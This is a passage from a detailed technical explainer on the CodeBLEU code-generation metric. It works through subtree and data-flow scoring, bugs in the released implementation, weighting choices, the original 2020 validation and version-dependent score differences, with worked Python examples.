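Because the score is a recall, added code lowers it only by changing a subtree that would otherwise match. A candidate that defines `f` correctly and then defines another function scores 7/8, since only the module's subtree fails to match. Adding fifty more functions after that leaves the score at 7/8, but a single unused line inside `f` lowers the score more than all of those functions together.

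This works well when a model adds a helper function or a usage example after its answer. But it also lets a candidate get credit for fragments in unrelated places, because CodeBLEU's implementation accepts a match anywhere in the file. BLEU limits this by dividing by the number of token sequences in the candidate, but the subtree score has no comparable limit.

Recall also changes when the reference and candidate are swapped. The extra-line candidate scores 5/8 against the reference. With the programs swapped, the denominator would be 10, because the additional assignment adds two subtrees. Five of the ten would match, giving 0.50 instead of 0.63. A score for generated code doesn't need to be symmetric, as a general measure of program similarity ideally would be, because the reference is treated as correct.

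### What the missing clip does

The released code does not clip the count, although the formula does. When the code finds a reference subtree in the candidate's list, it leaves the entry there, so another identical reference subtree can match the same entry again. The copy on Hugging Face, which users can load through that company's `evaluate` library, counts matches the same way.

The difference appears when the reference repeats a statement:

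```python
# reference
def total(a, b, c):
    t = a + b
    t = t + c
    return t

# candidate
def total(a, b, c):
    t = a + b
    return t
```

The candidate is wrong because it never adds `c`. The two assignments in the reference look different but have the same S-expression. Each contributes three subtrees (an expression statement, an assignment and a sum), so together they account for six of the reference's 11 subtrees. The candidate has three of those six.

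With clipping, those three subtrees match once each. The parameters and the return statement also match, while the block, the function definition and the module do not. The score is 5/11, or 0.45. Without clipping, the candidate's single assignment matches both of the reference's assignments, and the score is 8/11, or 0.73.

The gap widens with more repetition. If the reference had ten lines of this form and the candidate still had only one, the clipped score would be 5/35, or 0.14, while the released code would give 32/35, or 0.91. Statements that share a form are common in real code, for example in a constructor that copies a dozen arguments into an object's fields.

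Omitting clipping can only raise a score, and does so only when the reference contains more copies of a subtree than the candidate. A candidate still gains nothing by repeating a subtree, because the released code goes through the reference's subtrees and counts those that also appear in the candidate. The omission also reduces the effect described above for long functions. If one of twenty similar lines differs by a pair of parentheses, the changed assignment and its expression statement still match those in the other nineteen lines, so the released code gives 62/65, whereas clipping would give 60/65.

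Later papers describe the count in different ways. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) repeats the clipped formula under the name ASTSim. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which trains a model to raise the score, defines the numerator as the intersection of the two programs' subtrees. An intersection of sets would count a repeated subtree only once, however often it appeared in both programs. Two papers can therefore report different subtree match scores for the same pair of programs.

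### Comments, several references and whole test sets

Before parsing, the released code tries to delete comments from both programs. It always passes `java` to the function that does this, even when the programs are in another language. This causes two problems for Python.

Python comments start with `#`, which doesn't mark a comment in Java, so they stay in the program. Tree-sitter gives each one a named `comment` node, which appears in the S-expression. A comment between the two lines of the reference function's body would change the block, the function definition and the module, reducing the score to 5/8. This probably explains the low scores that *Beyond Surface Alignment* reported for turning docstrings into comments. If the code had removed Python's comments and docstrings as intended, the two versions would have had the same tree.

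The deletion step also affects integer division. In Java, `//` begins a comment, but in Python it divides and rounds down. The step therefore turns `return a // b` into `return a`, and a candidate that omits the division gets full marks.

When a task has more than one reference, the released subtree code adds up the matches over all the references and divides by the total number of subtrees in them. A candidate that exactly copies one reference can therefore score below 1, whereas under BLEU it would get 1. Suppose the original function and the inlined version are both references, and a model produces the inlined version. It matches two of the eight subtrees in the original and all six in the inlined version, so it scores 8/14, or 0.57. If the inlined version were the only reference, the candidate would score 1, so adding a second correct reference lowers its score.

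The code pools a whole test set in the same way. It adds up the matches for all tasks and divides by the total number of subtrees, so a function with 80 subtrees has ten times the influence of one with eight. If a model matches all 8 subtrees in the short function and 20 of 80 in the long one, the pooled score is 28/88, or 0.32, while the average of the two separate scores is 0.63.

These numbers also depend on the grammar. If a new version of the Python grammar no longer produced an `expression_statement` node, the reference function would have seven subtrees instead of eight. The parentheses candidate's score would rise from 0.38 to 0.43 (3/7), and the extra-line candidate's would fall from 0.63 to 0.57 (4/7), without any change to the programs. For this reason, the documentation for version 0.8.0 of the unofficial package, from November 2026, advises users to record the versions of CodeBLEU,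 tree-sitter and the grammar with their results.

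## How CodeBLEU extracts and compares variable flow

Ren and colleagues added a second structural score to CodeBLEU because of mistakes like the one in their array example, where the candidate returns the wrong variable. Changing `return y` to `return x` there leaves the subtree score at 100 and BLEU at 95.47. The second score compares where values come from:

```text
                   candidate data-flow items that match the reference (clipped)
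data-flow score =  ------------------------------------------------------------
                   all data-flow items of the reference
```

A data-flow item records one variable at one place in the program, together with the variables its value comes from. The data-flow score, like the subtree score, is a recall, so extra items in the candidate do not lower it directly.

### The graph behind the score

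The items come from a graph that Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020) designed to train GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code, on the relations between variables as well as on the text. In their graph, every occurrence of a variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second gets its value from the first. For an assignment `x = expr`, arrows run from all the variables in `expr` to `x`.

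This function has the same pattern as their main example:

```python
def larger(a, b):
    x = 0
    if b > a:
        x = b
    else:
        x = a
    return x
```

The name `x` occurs four times. The returned `x` gets its value from one of the two branches, never from the `x = 0` at the top, so the graph has arrows to the returned `x` only from the `x` in each branch.

Guo and colleagues preferred this graph to a syntax tree partly because it avoids the tree's deep nesting. They also write that a program's data flow is the same under different grammars. This is true of data flow as a concept, but a program that extracts the graph still has to recognise assignments and loops by the names of their syntax nodes. For example, Microsoft's released CodeBLEU code also uses its C# extractor for C and C++. The extractor looks for a `variable_declarator` node, but the equivalent in tree-sitter's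 C grammar is `init_declarator`, so it finds no link between `s` and either `x` or `y` in the C line `int s = x + y;`.

### How the extractor reads a Python program

Microsoft's Python extractor goes through the tree-sitter tree and keeps a table of the places where each name last received a value. Three rules cover most code:

- If a name is not yet in the table, the extractor adds it and records an item with no sources, such as `x comesFrom []`.
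- If a name is already in the table, the extractor records that it comes from its own latest definition, as in `x comesFrom [x]`.
- For an assignment, the extractor reads the right side first. It then records an item such as `s computedFrom [x, y]` for the variable on the left and updates that variable's entry in the table.

Reading the right side first matters in a line like `s = s + 1`, where the `s` on the right still has its old value.

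In the reference function, the extractor first finds the function name `f` and the parameters `x` and `y`, none of which have sources. It then reads the sum, where `x` and `y` come from the parameters, and records that `s` comes from both. Finally, it records that the returned `s` comes from the assignment. This makes seven items. The code then removes every item that has no sources and that no other item refers to, which removes `f` and leaves six.

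An `if` statement can leave a variable with several possible definitions. The extractor processes each branch with its own copy of the table and merges the copies afterwards. In `larger`, the merged table lists both branch assignments for `x`. If there is no `else`, the merge also includes the table from before the `if`, because the condition may be false, leaving the old value in place.

Loops need another step, because a value can pass from one round to the next:

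```python
def total(xs):
    t = 0
    for x in xs:
        t = t + x
    return t
```

In the first iteration, the `t` on the right comes from `t = 0`. In later iterations, it comes from the assignment inside the loop, which the extractor has not yet reached when it first reads the right side. The extractor therefore reads the whole loop twice and combines the results, so that the `t` on the right has both definitions. After the loop, however, the table contains only the definition from inside the loop, so the extractor misses the case where `xs` is empty and the function returns the original 0.

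### Numbering and counting

The scorer next replaces the program's names with neutral ones. It goes through the items in the order of their places in the program and numbers each name when it first appears, starting with `var_0`. Within an item, it numbers the sources before the variable that receives the value. One numbering covers the whole program. The reference function has these six items:

| Place in the program | Original item | Item after renaming |
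|---|---|---|
| `x` in the header | `x comesFrom []` | `var_0 comesFrom []` |
| `y` in the header | `y comesFrom []` | `var_1 comesFrom []` |
| `s` in the assignment | `s computedFrom [x, y]` | `var_2 computedFrom [var_0, var_1]` |
| `x` in the sum | `x comesFrom [x]` | `var_0 comesFrom [var_0]` |
| `y` in the sum | `y comesFrom [y]` | `var_1 comesFrom [var_1]` |
| `s` in the return | `s comesFrom [s]` | `var_2 comesFrom [var_2]` |

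For each reference item, the scorer looks for an identical item in the candidate's list. If it finds one, it counts a match and deletes that item from the list. This deletion is the clipping step that Microsoft's subtree code leaves out.

Clipping lowers the score in the Java example with four differences. Ren and colleagues find three items in the reference: `var_0 comesFrom []` and two copies of `var_0 comesFrom [var_0]`. The candidate has the first item but only one copy of the second, because it uses the undeclared name `c` in place of `d`, so it scores 2/3. Without clipping, the single copy would match twice and the candidate would score 3/3.

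### The data-flow scores of the five candidates

| Candidate | Correct? | Items in candidate | Matches | Data-flow score | Subtree score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| renamed | yes | 6 | 6/6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| parentheses | yes | 6 | 6/6 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| minus | no | 6 | 6/6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| extra-line | yes | 8 | 4/6 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| inlined | yes | 4 | 4/6 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The parentheses candidate's score rises most with the change of method, because parentheses are not variables and the extractor skips them. The inlined candidate also scores higher than before. It loses the two items for `s`, which it doesn't have, but its parameters and their uses all match. The minus candidate still gets a full score because the items don't include operators.

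The score drops only slightly for the kind of mistake Ren and colleagues had in mind. If a candidate ends with `return x` where the reference function has `return s`, only the last item fails to match, and the score is 5/6, or 0.83. That is higher than the scores of the extra-line and inlined candidates, which are both correct.

The data-flow comparison also distinguishes the two snippets from *CSSG* that set `z = x + 1` and `z = y + 1`, whose syntax trees are identical once names are removed. The second snippet matches six of the first snippet's eight items, so it scores 0.75.

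### Why an unused line changes the score

The extra-line candidate contains all the relations of the reference, and it still loses two of the six items. The cause is the numbering. The line `n = 0` comes before `s = x + y`, so the constant becomes `var_2`, `n` becomes `var_3`, and `s` becomes `var_4`:

```text
reference:   var_2 computedFrom [var_0, var_1]
             var_2 comesFrom [var_2]

extra-line:  var_4 computedFrom [var_0, var_1]
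             var_4 comesFrom [var_4]
```

If the same unused line came after the assignment to `s`, `s` would keep the number 2 and the candidate would score 6/6. In a longer function, a new name near the top changes the number of every variable that first appears after it, so most of the items containing those variables no longer match.

A harmful extra line can lower the score less than this harmless one. If the extra line is `return 0`, so that the function always returns 0, the scorer removes the constant because it has no sources and no other item refers to it. The remaining six items match, and the candidate gets 1.00, compared with 0.67 for the correct candidate.

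Rewriting a loop causes similar shifts. These two functions both add the numbers from 0 to `n - 1`:

```python
# reference
def total(n):
    t = 0
    for i in range(n):
        t = t + i
    return t

# candidate
def total(n):
    t = 0
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        t = t + i
        i = i + 1
    return t
```

The candidate matches seven of the reference's ten items, for a score of 0.70. In the reference, `range` becomes `var_3` and `i` becomes `var_4`. In the candidate, `i` becomes `var_3`, so the three reference items that contain `i` have no match. One of the seven matches is accidental. The candidate's `i` matches the reference's `range` because both become `var_3`.

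Besides unused lines, dead code includes code that never runs. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* inserts such code inside a loop that runs zero times or an `if` whose condition is always false. It takes its code changes from *ReCode* (2022), a benchmark of how well code models cope with altered prompts. The extractor does not evaluate conditions, so it treats assignments in the inserted code like any others.

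Numbering the names separately within each item, in order of appearance, would solve the problem of the unused line, and the extra-line candidate would get 6/6. Microsoft's file contains a function that does this, although the scorer never calls it. With separate numbering, however, `x comesFrom [x]` and `s comesFrom [s]` would both become `var_0 comesFrom [var_0]`. The scorer would then miss the mistake that motivated the score, because it could no longer distinguish `return x` from `return s`.

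A better scorer could pair variables to get the most matches, instead of pairing them by order of appearance. It would pair the candidate's `s` with the reference's `s` regardless of which variables appeared earlier. This would take more computation, because the number of possible pairings grows quickly with the number of variables.

### Operators, operand order and constants

In the example from the `codebleu` package for Ren and colleagues' measure, which compares `a + b` with `second + first`, the data-flow score is 1.0, like the subtree score. The data-flow items explain why:

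| Reference: `sum(first, second)` | Candidate: `add(a, b)` |
|---|---|
| `var_0 comesFrom []` | `var_0 comesFrom []` |
| `var_1 comesFrom []` | `var_1 comesFrom []` |
| `var_1 comesFrom [var_1]` | `var_0 comesFrom [var_0]` |
| `var_0 comesFrom [var_0]` | `var_1 comesFrom [var_1]` |

The last two items are in the opposite order, but the scorer accepts a match anywhere in the list. All four match.

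If both functions subtracted, the items would not change, because the extractor ignores operators. Both structural scores would stay at 1.0, even though the reference would return 1 and the candidate would return -1 for the inputs 2 and 3.

Operand order affects the score if the function stores the result before returning it. The reference's `s = second + first` gives `var_2 computedFrom [var_1, var_0]`, while the candidate's `t = a + b` gives `var_2 computedFrom [var_0, var_1]`. The scorer compares the source lists in order, so the two items do not match and the candidate gets 5/6. It would get the same score if both programs used subtraction, even though swapping the operands would then reverse the sign of the result instead of leaving it unchanged.

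Constants count as sources in assignments. To find the variables in an expression, Microsoft's helper function takes every leaf of the tree whose node type differs from its text. It skips the plus sign, whose type is `+`, but keeps the number `0`, whose type is `integer`, as if it were a variable named `0`. The scorer then replaces the number with a neutral name, as it does with variables. As a result, `n = 0` and `n = 7` produce the same items, as do `t = x * 2` and `t = x * 3`. Replacing `0` with `"0"` also leaves the items unchanged, although the subtree score distinguishes the two by type.

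When a constant is repeated, the score can drop for one wrong value but not for two. Suppose the reference sets `a = 0` and `b = 0`, so both lines share one source. A candidate that changes both zeros to 1 gets a full score, because its two lines also share a source. A candidate that changes only the second zero gets 2/4, because its two constants are now numbered separately.

A constant can also take the place of a variable. Replacing `y` with `2` in the reference function's sum gave a subtree score of only 2/8 but a data-flow score of 5/6. The parameter `y` is now unused, so the scorer removes its item, and the constant takes the free number `var_1`. The item for `s` then matches exactly, and only the item for the use of `y` has no match.

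### Which definition a value came from

The extractor records each source's position in the program, but the scorer discards the positions before it compares the items. Ren and colleagues explain this as a simplification. Some of it is necessary, since adding a line or a pair of parentheses would otherwise change all the later positions. But it also removes the distinction in Guo and colleagues' graph between different definitions of the same variable.

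In `larger`, the returned `x` comes from one of the two branches. Suppose a candidate leaves out the `else`, so that `x = a` always runs after the `if`:

```python
def larger(a, b):
    x = 0
    if b > a:
        x = b
    x = a
    return x
```

This function always returns `a`. The extractor correctly finds that the returned `x` now has only one possible definition, the last assignment. But the item is `x comesFrom [x]` in both programs, and all 11 items of the reference match. The subtree score does fall, because the tree no longer has an `else`.

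Swapping the two assignments makes the function return the smaller number, but both structural scores are still at their maximum. None of the items connects either assignment to the condition `b > a`. Program dependence graphs add such connections, called control dependencies.

Much of the extractor's work on branches and loops therefore has little effect on the score. It can still affect whether a use has a source, or whether an early definition stays in the list. For example, a reference function could take `a`, `b` and `c`, run the earlier lines `t = a * b` and `u = t + c`, and return `u`. If a candidate swaps the two lines, the extractor finds no source for the use of `t`, so one of the ten items does not match. The data-flow score is then 0.90, while the subtree score is 1.00.

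Combining the two readings of a loop can also make the score vary between runs. Microsoft's code merges the source names with a Python set, and the order of strings in a set can change each time Python starts. In `total(xs)`, the item for the sum may list `t` before or after `x`. A correct candidate that uses other names may get the opposite order, and then that item fails to match, so the candidate scores 9/9 on some runs and 8/9 on others. Fixing Python's hash seed makes the result repeatable, but the score still depends on which seed is used.

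### Assignments that the extractor misreads

The three basic rules do not correctly describe the data flow of some common Python statements. For example, `t += x` adds `x` to the old value of `t`, but the extractor lists only what is on the right side. It therefore records `t computedFrom [x]`, the same item as for `t = x`.

This makes some scores too low and others too high. If the loop in `total(xs)` contains `t = t + x`, a candidate with the equivalent `t += x` matches seven of nine items and scores 0.78. If the reference contains `t += x`, a candidate with `t = x` scores 1.00, although it returns the last number in the list instead of the total. The subtree score does distinguish `t += x` from `t = x`, because they have different node types.

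The extractor splits an object field such as `p.total` into two separate names, `p` and `total`. It doesn't track which object a field belongs to, so it incorrectly treats an assignment to `q.total` as the latest definition of the `total` in `p.total` as well.

The extractor can also pair the wrong parts of an assignment to a field. To handle statements such as `a, b = b, a`, it counts the parts on each side and pairs them in order if the counts are equal. The left side of `p.total = a + b` has three parts (`p`, `.` and `total`), and so does the right side (`a`, `+` and `b`). The extractor therefore pairs `p` with `a` and `total` with `b`, and records neither `p` nor `total` as coming from both `a` and `b`.

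Adding parentheses around the sum makes this worse. The three parts on the right are then the opening parenthesis, the sum and the closing parenthesis, and the extractor pairs the sum with the dot. In a function that takes `p`, `a` and `b`, makes this assignment and returns `p`, the parentheses reduce the score from 7/7 to 5/7. In the example function, the same harmless parentheses leave the score unchanged only because `s` is a plain variable.

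For an assignment to a list element, such as `a[i] = x`, the extractor records that both `a` and `i` come from `x`. The statement changes the list but not the index, so the link to `i` is wrong.

### Aliases, scopes and other functions

Two names are aliases if they refer to the same object:

```python
def add_one(a):
    b = a
    b.append(1)
    return a
```

Here `a` and `b` are the same list, so `b.append(1)` also changes the list that the function returns. The extractor records no connection between that line and the returned `a`. A candidate that calls `b.count(1)` instead only counts the 1s in the list and returns the list unchanged. All five of the reference's data-flow items still match, and the subtree score is also 1.00.

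The extractor also does not follow values from one function into another. If a program calls `helper(x)`, it treats `helper` and `x` as two sources of the result, without linking `x` to the parameter inside `helper`. It does carry its table from one function definition to the next, which creates links that do not exist:

```python
# reference
def first(x):
    return x

def second(x):
    return x

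# candidate
def first(x):
    return x

def second(z):
    return z
```

When the extractor reaches the second function in the reference, `x` is already in the table, so the extractor records that this parameter comes from the first function's `x`, though the two are unrelated. The candidate names that parameter `z`, so the false link disappears and only two of the four items match. This halves the candidate's score, even though renaming should not affect it.

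In *COMEX*, Das, Mathews and colleagues (2023) criticised the GraphCodeBERT extractor for missing flow between functions and mishandling scopes and loops. Their tool builds graphs of Java and C# programs. It first works out the order in which statements can run, then uses reaching definition analysis to find which definitions may still hold at each statement. A second pass follows values through calls between functions. This takes more computation and still does not solve aliasing in general. Precise alias analysis needs a lot of computation and usually requires code that compiles, so Das and colleagues use an approximation.

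This is a reasonable compromise for a scorer of generated code, which often has to handle fragments. *MatchFixAgent* (2025), which checks and repairs translations between programming languages, also keeps its data-flow analysis simple. It labels each variable in a statement as a definition or a use and links the two into chains. According to its description, the analysis does not handle aliasing, concurrency (parts of a program running at the same time) or context sensitivity (distinguishing calls to the same function from different places). But MatchFixAgent gives the graphs to a language model, which also looks for differences in the code. This check ends early if the similarity is above a set threshold. CodeBLEU puts the count of matching items into its score without a further check.

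Reaching-definition analysis would correct some false links, but it would not by itself handle subtraction. The scorer would also have to record the operator and treat `x + y` and `y + x` as equal, but not `x - y` and `y - x`.

### When the reference has no items

Some programs have no data-flow items at all:

```python
def version():
    return "1.2"
```

The scorer removes the function name and the text because they have no sources and no other item refers to them. This leaves no items, so the denominator is zero, and Microsoft's code returns a score of 0 with a warning that the user should consider ignoring the score. An exact copy of this function therefore gets 0, the same as an unrelated program. A single-line completion such as `return s` also has no items, because the line that gives `s` its value is outside the fragment.

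As with subtrees, the code pools the counts of a whole test set, so a reference without data-flow items adds nothing to the totals, and the candidate for that task has no effect on the data-flow score. The warning appears only if no reference in the set has any items.

If the extractor fails on a program, the code catches the error and continues with an empty list. A candidate that triggers this failure gets the same score as one that matches nothing, while a failure on the reference removes the task from the total. Neither failure produces a message that names the program.

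This comparison therefore works poorly on short code, even when the code has a few items. *CFCEval* (2025), a method for evaluating the security of generated code, leaves out both syntax-tree and data-flow comparison because they are often unreliable or impossible on short snippets. It compares the sequences of keywords and operators instead. That would distinguish the minus candidate from the reference, since their operators differ, but not `return x` from `return s`.

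## How CodeBLEU combines its parts, and how it was validated

CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four scores:

```text
CodeBLEU = α · BLEU  +  β · keyword-weighted token score
         + γ · subtree score  +  δ · data-flow score
```

The weights α, β, γ and δ add up to 1. By default each is 0.25, which makes CodeBLEU the average of its parts, but Ren and colleagues recommend 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which puts 80% of the weight on the syntax-tree and data-flow scores.

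### The keyword-weighted token score

A programming language has only a few keywords, the reserved words such as `return` and `int`. Ren and colleagues argue that a match on a keyword should count for more than a match on another token. CodeBLEU's keyword-weighted score compares single tokens and gives each keyword five times the weight of any other token. The score is the total weight of the candidate's matched tokens, with clipping, divided by the total weight of all its tokens. If the candidate has c tokens and the reference has a larger number r, the score is multiplied by e^(1 − r/c), BLEU's penalty for short candidates.

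The minus candidate has 13 ordinary tokens and two keywords, `def` and `return`, so its total weight is 23. Only the minus sign has no match. Operators are ordinary tokens with a weight of 1, so the score is 22/23, or 0.96. Every token of the inlined candidate also occurs in the reference, but the candidate has 12 tokens against 15, and the penalty reduces its score from 1 to 0.78. Token order has no effect, so a candidate with `y - x` where the reference has `x - y` loses no points.

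### Adding up the parts

In the Java example with four differences, BLEU is 75.43, the keyword-weighted score is 74.91, the subtree score is 61.90 and the data-flow score is 66.67. These average 69.73, the CodeBLEU score that Ren and colleagues give. The recommended weights would give 66.46. In their second example, where only local variable names differ, they correctly average 75.71, 76.46, 100 and 100 to get 88.04, but the caption gives 68.14 for BLEU and 83.97 for CodeBLEU.

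For the five candidates, the formulas give these totals:

| Candidate | Correct? | BLEU | Keyword-weighted | Subtree | Data flow | CodeBLEU, equal weights | CodeBLEU, recommended weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| renamed | yes | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| parentheses | yes | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| minus | no | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
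| extra-line | yes | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| inlined | yes | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The wrong program has the highest total with either set of weights. It has the highest BLEU score, and its only error doesn't lower either structural score, so no choice of weights could put it below all the correct candidates. The recommended weights raise the renamed candidate's total a good deal, but they also raise the total for minus and lower the other three.

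### The 2020 validation

Ren and colleagues tested whether CodeBLEU scores agree with programmers' judgement on three tasks. In text-to-code, a system writes a Java method from its documentation and the other members of the class. In code translation, it turns Java methods from four open-source projects into C#. In code refinement, it repairs buggy Java functions.

The CodeBLEU paper compared four systems on text-to-code, four on translation and three on bug fixing. Most were neural models of the time, including one based on GPT-2, but the fourth translation system was a group of human programmers. For each task, the automatic scores were computed on 500 randomly chosen test examples. Ten people who knew Java and C# then rated the systems' outputs for 50 of the inputs, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). All ten saw the outputs in the same shuffled order.

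The results for each system were:

| Task and system | BLEU | Exact match (%) | CodeBLEU | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-code 1 | 12.02 | 3.05 | 18.04 | 1.888 |
| Text-to-code 2 | 16.82 | 10.50 | 21.71 | 1.990 |
| Text-to-code 3 | 21.18 | 17.35 | 24.95 | 2.558 |
| Text-to-code 4 | 26.45 | 20.10 | 30.96 | 3.125 |
| Translation 1 | 44.53 | 13.20 | 45.71 | 3.250 |
| Translation 2 | 54.84 | 31.75 | 61.14 | 3.771 |
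| Translation 3 | 80.18 | 60.20 | 82.74 | 4.036 |
| Translation 4 (human) | 81.14 | 63.50 | 84.75 | 4.252 |
| Bug fixing 1 | 90.35 | 3.00 | 80.81 | 1.378 |
| Bug fixing 2 | 91.40 | 7.01 | 82.16 | 1.545 |
| Bug fixing 3 | 92.80 | 17.60 | 83.85 | 2.022 |

A CodeBLEU score is hard to interpret without knowing the task. The weakest bug-fixing system scored 80.81 and received a mean rating of 1.378, while the best text-to-code system scored 30.96 and received a mean rating of 3.125. A buggy function usually differs from its repaired version in only a few tokens, so a system that leaves most of the function unchanged scores high whether or not it fixes the bug.

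Ren and colleagues measured agreement by calculating the Pearson correlation between each score and the ratings. The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation.

| Score | Text-to-code | Translation | Bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| Exact match | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| Keyword-weighted | 0.960 | 0.934 | 0.985 |
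| Subtree | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| Data flow | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| CodeBLEU, recommended weights | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.980 |

CodeBLEU correlated better with the judges' ratings than BLEU did on all three tasks, and better than exact match did on two. On the third, bug fixing, exact match had a correlation of 0.999 and CodeBLEU 0.979. Ren and colleagues explain that a small bug usually has only one fix, which the judges also had in mind when they rated the outputs.

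The case for combining four parts is weaker. The subtree score alone had a higher correlation than the equally weighted total on text-to-code and translation, and the data-flow score alone had a higher correlation on all three tasks, though by small margins. Weighting the keywords raised BLEU's correlation on bug fixing but lowered it on the other two tasks.

Ren and colleagues tried seven weight settings, in steps from (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4), and recommended the last. Compared with equal weights, it raised the correlations by 0.004, 0.005 and 0.001. An eighth setting, (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4), did better on bug fixing, with a correlation of 0.984. They chose the weights on the same systems and ratings that they used to report the improvement, so the gains may not carry over to other data.

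### Why these correlations say little about single programs

Each correlation is calculated from three or four points, because every system contributes one average score and one average rating. On all three tasks, BLEU, exact match and CodeBLEU ranked the systems in the same order as the judges did. Within a task, the metrics' correlations therefore differ only because the gaps between the systems' scores differ from metric to metric. Numbering the systems 1, 2, 3 and so on from worst to best, and using those numbers as scores, would give correlations of 0.966, 0.977 and 0.963 with the judges' ratings. The second figure, for translation, is higher than CodeBLEU's 0.970.

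With only three points, a high correlation could also be due to chance. Two unrelated sets of three normally distributed numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.979, or at most -0.979, about 13% of the time.

Ren and colleagues checked whether the differences in CodeBLEU between systems were reliable. They split the 500 examples into 20 blocks of 25, scored each block, and compared neighbouring systems with a paired t-test. All the t-statistics were 2.1 or higher, above the 1.7 needed for 95% significance. This makes it unlikely that the differences were due to chance in which examples were chosen, but it doesn't show whether higher-scoring programs are better.

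Averages can also rank systems correctly when the scores of single programs are misleading. Suppose two systems each attempt ten tasks like the reference function:

| Output | CodeBLEU | Correct? | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact copy | 1.00 | yes | 2 | 4 |
| inlined version | 0.57 | yes | 0 | 2 |
| minus version | 0.94 | no | 2 | 2 |
| unrelated code | 0.10 | no | 6 | 2 |

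The weaker system averages 0.45 and solves two tasks, while the stronger one averages 0.72 and solves six, so CodeBLEU ranks the systems correctly. But for the stronger system, both minus versions score far above both inlined versions, so anyone who used the score to choose between a minus version and an inlined one would pick the wrong program. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to compare scores with judgements program by program, as later independent studies did.

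### The same programs, a different score

Anyone who reports a CodeBLEU score also has to choose an implementation. The unofficial `codebleu` package for Ren and colleagues' measure uses equal weights by default, not the recommended ones. Its documentation has long included the example that compares `a + b` with `second + first`. In release 0.2.1, Ren and colleagues' measure came to 0.5537 for this pair. In release 0.8.0, from November 2026, it is 0.7135:

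| Part | Release 0.2.1 | Release 0.8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.1041 | 0.1042 |
| Keyword-weighted | 0.1109 | 0.7500 |
| Subtree | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Data flow | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.5537 | 0.7135 |

Almost the whole change comes from the keyword-weighted score. The new value follows from the paper's single-token formula, in which the matched tokens have a weight of 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The old value fits a calculation that applies the keyword weights to single tokens but then, like BLEU, multiplies by the unweighted shares for runs of two, three and four tokens. That made the keyword-weighted score nearly the same as BLEU, so at equal weights nearly half the total depended on token sequences.

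The 2020 experiments may have used the longer calculation too. In both of Ren and colleagues' examples, the keyword-weighted score is within one point of BLEU, whereas a score based only on single tokens would normally be well above BLEU, as it is for all five candidates. If the experiments did use the longer calculation, the published correlations are for a slightly different measure from the one the paper defines.

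The maintainers of the CodeBLEU package warn about grammar updates and direct users to notes on metric definitions and score changes before they compare results with earlier releases. A difference of 0.16 between two releases is larger than many differences between models, so a score from a 2024 paper cannot be compared with one from release 0.8.0 unless someone recalculates the older score.

Formatting can also affect the score, because the package splits code into tokens at spaces and line breaks unless the user supplies another method. It treats `s = x + y` as five tokens and `s=x+y` as one. If a candidate copies the reference function exactly but leaves out the spaces in that line, its BLEU score falls from 1 to about 0.13, even with the package's smoothing, while the two structural scores stay at 1. The documentation's example avoids this problem by putting spaces around all the brackets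 and commas.

### CodeBLEU at an X-ray beamline

*VISION* (Mathur, Yager and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for scientists who run X-ray experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory. One of its parts translates plain-language instructions into Python commands for the instrument. The researchers had no simulated instrument to run the code on, so they used the `codebleu` package, with equal weights, to compare the code with reference programs.

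Mathur and colleagues used CodeBLEU for only six of their 126 test cases, those with loops or conditions. The other 120 needed only a line or two of code, and the package carried a warning against using the data-flow score on single lines, which often have no data flow. For those cases, they relied on exact match and edit distance. Qwen2.5-Coder scored highest on the six, with 0.79, but the researchers had built the references partly from its outputs and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they note that this may favour both models.

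They also examined one of the six cases closely. The instruction was to scan an angle from 0.05 to 1.5 degrees in steps of 0.02, with a half-second exposure at each step. One of the reference programs is a loop over a variable named `th`, with the end of the range written as `1.5+0.02`, without spaces. Each step sets the angle and then calls `sam.measure(0.5)`.

Another reference names the loop variable `angle`, puts spaces around the plus sign and writes the last line as `sam.measure(exposure_time=0.5)`. The outputs of Qwen2.5-Coder and Mistral-NeMo also named the parameter. All four programs do the same thing, but the scores depended heavily on the reference:

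| Reference | Model | BLEU | Keyword-weighted | Subtree | Data flow | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| parameter named | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.556 | 0.570 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.782 |
| parameter named | Mistral-NeMo | 0.058 | 0.062 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.530 |
| parameter not named | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.053 | 0.077 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.433 |
| parameter not named | Mistral-NeMo | 0.841 | 0.856 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.824 |

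Qwen2.5-Coder is clearly ahead with the first reference, but switching to the second puts Mistral-NeMo clearly ahead. Most of the change comes from the token scores, which depend on the loop variable's name and the spaces around the plus sign.

The subtree score drops from 1.000 to 0.600 for a different reason. Naming the parameter adds a node to the argument list, which changes every subtree containing that list, as with the parentheses candidate. Of the 15 subtrees in the reference, which doesn't name the parameter, six fail to match: the argument list, the call, the statement, the loop body, the loop and the module. This leaves 9/15. CodeBLEU has no access to the definition of `measure`, so it cannot determine that the first argument is the exposure time.

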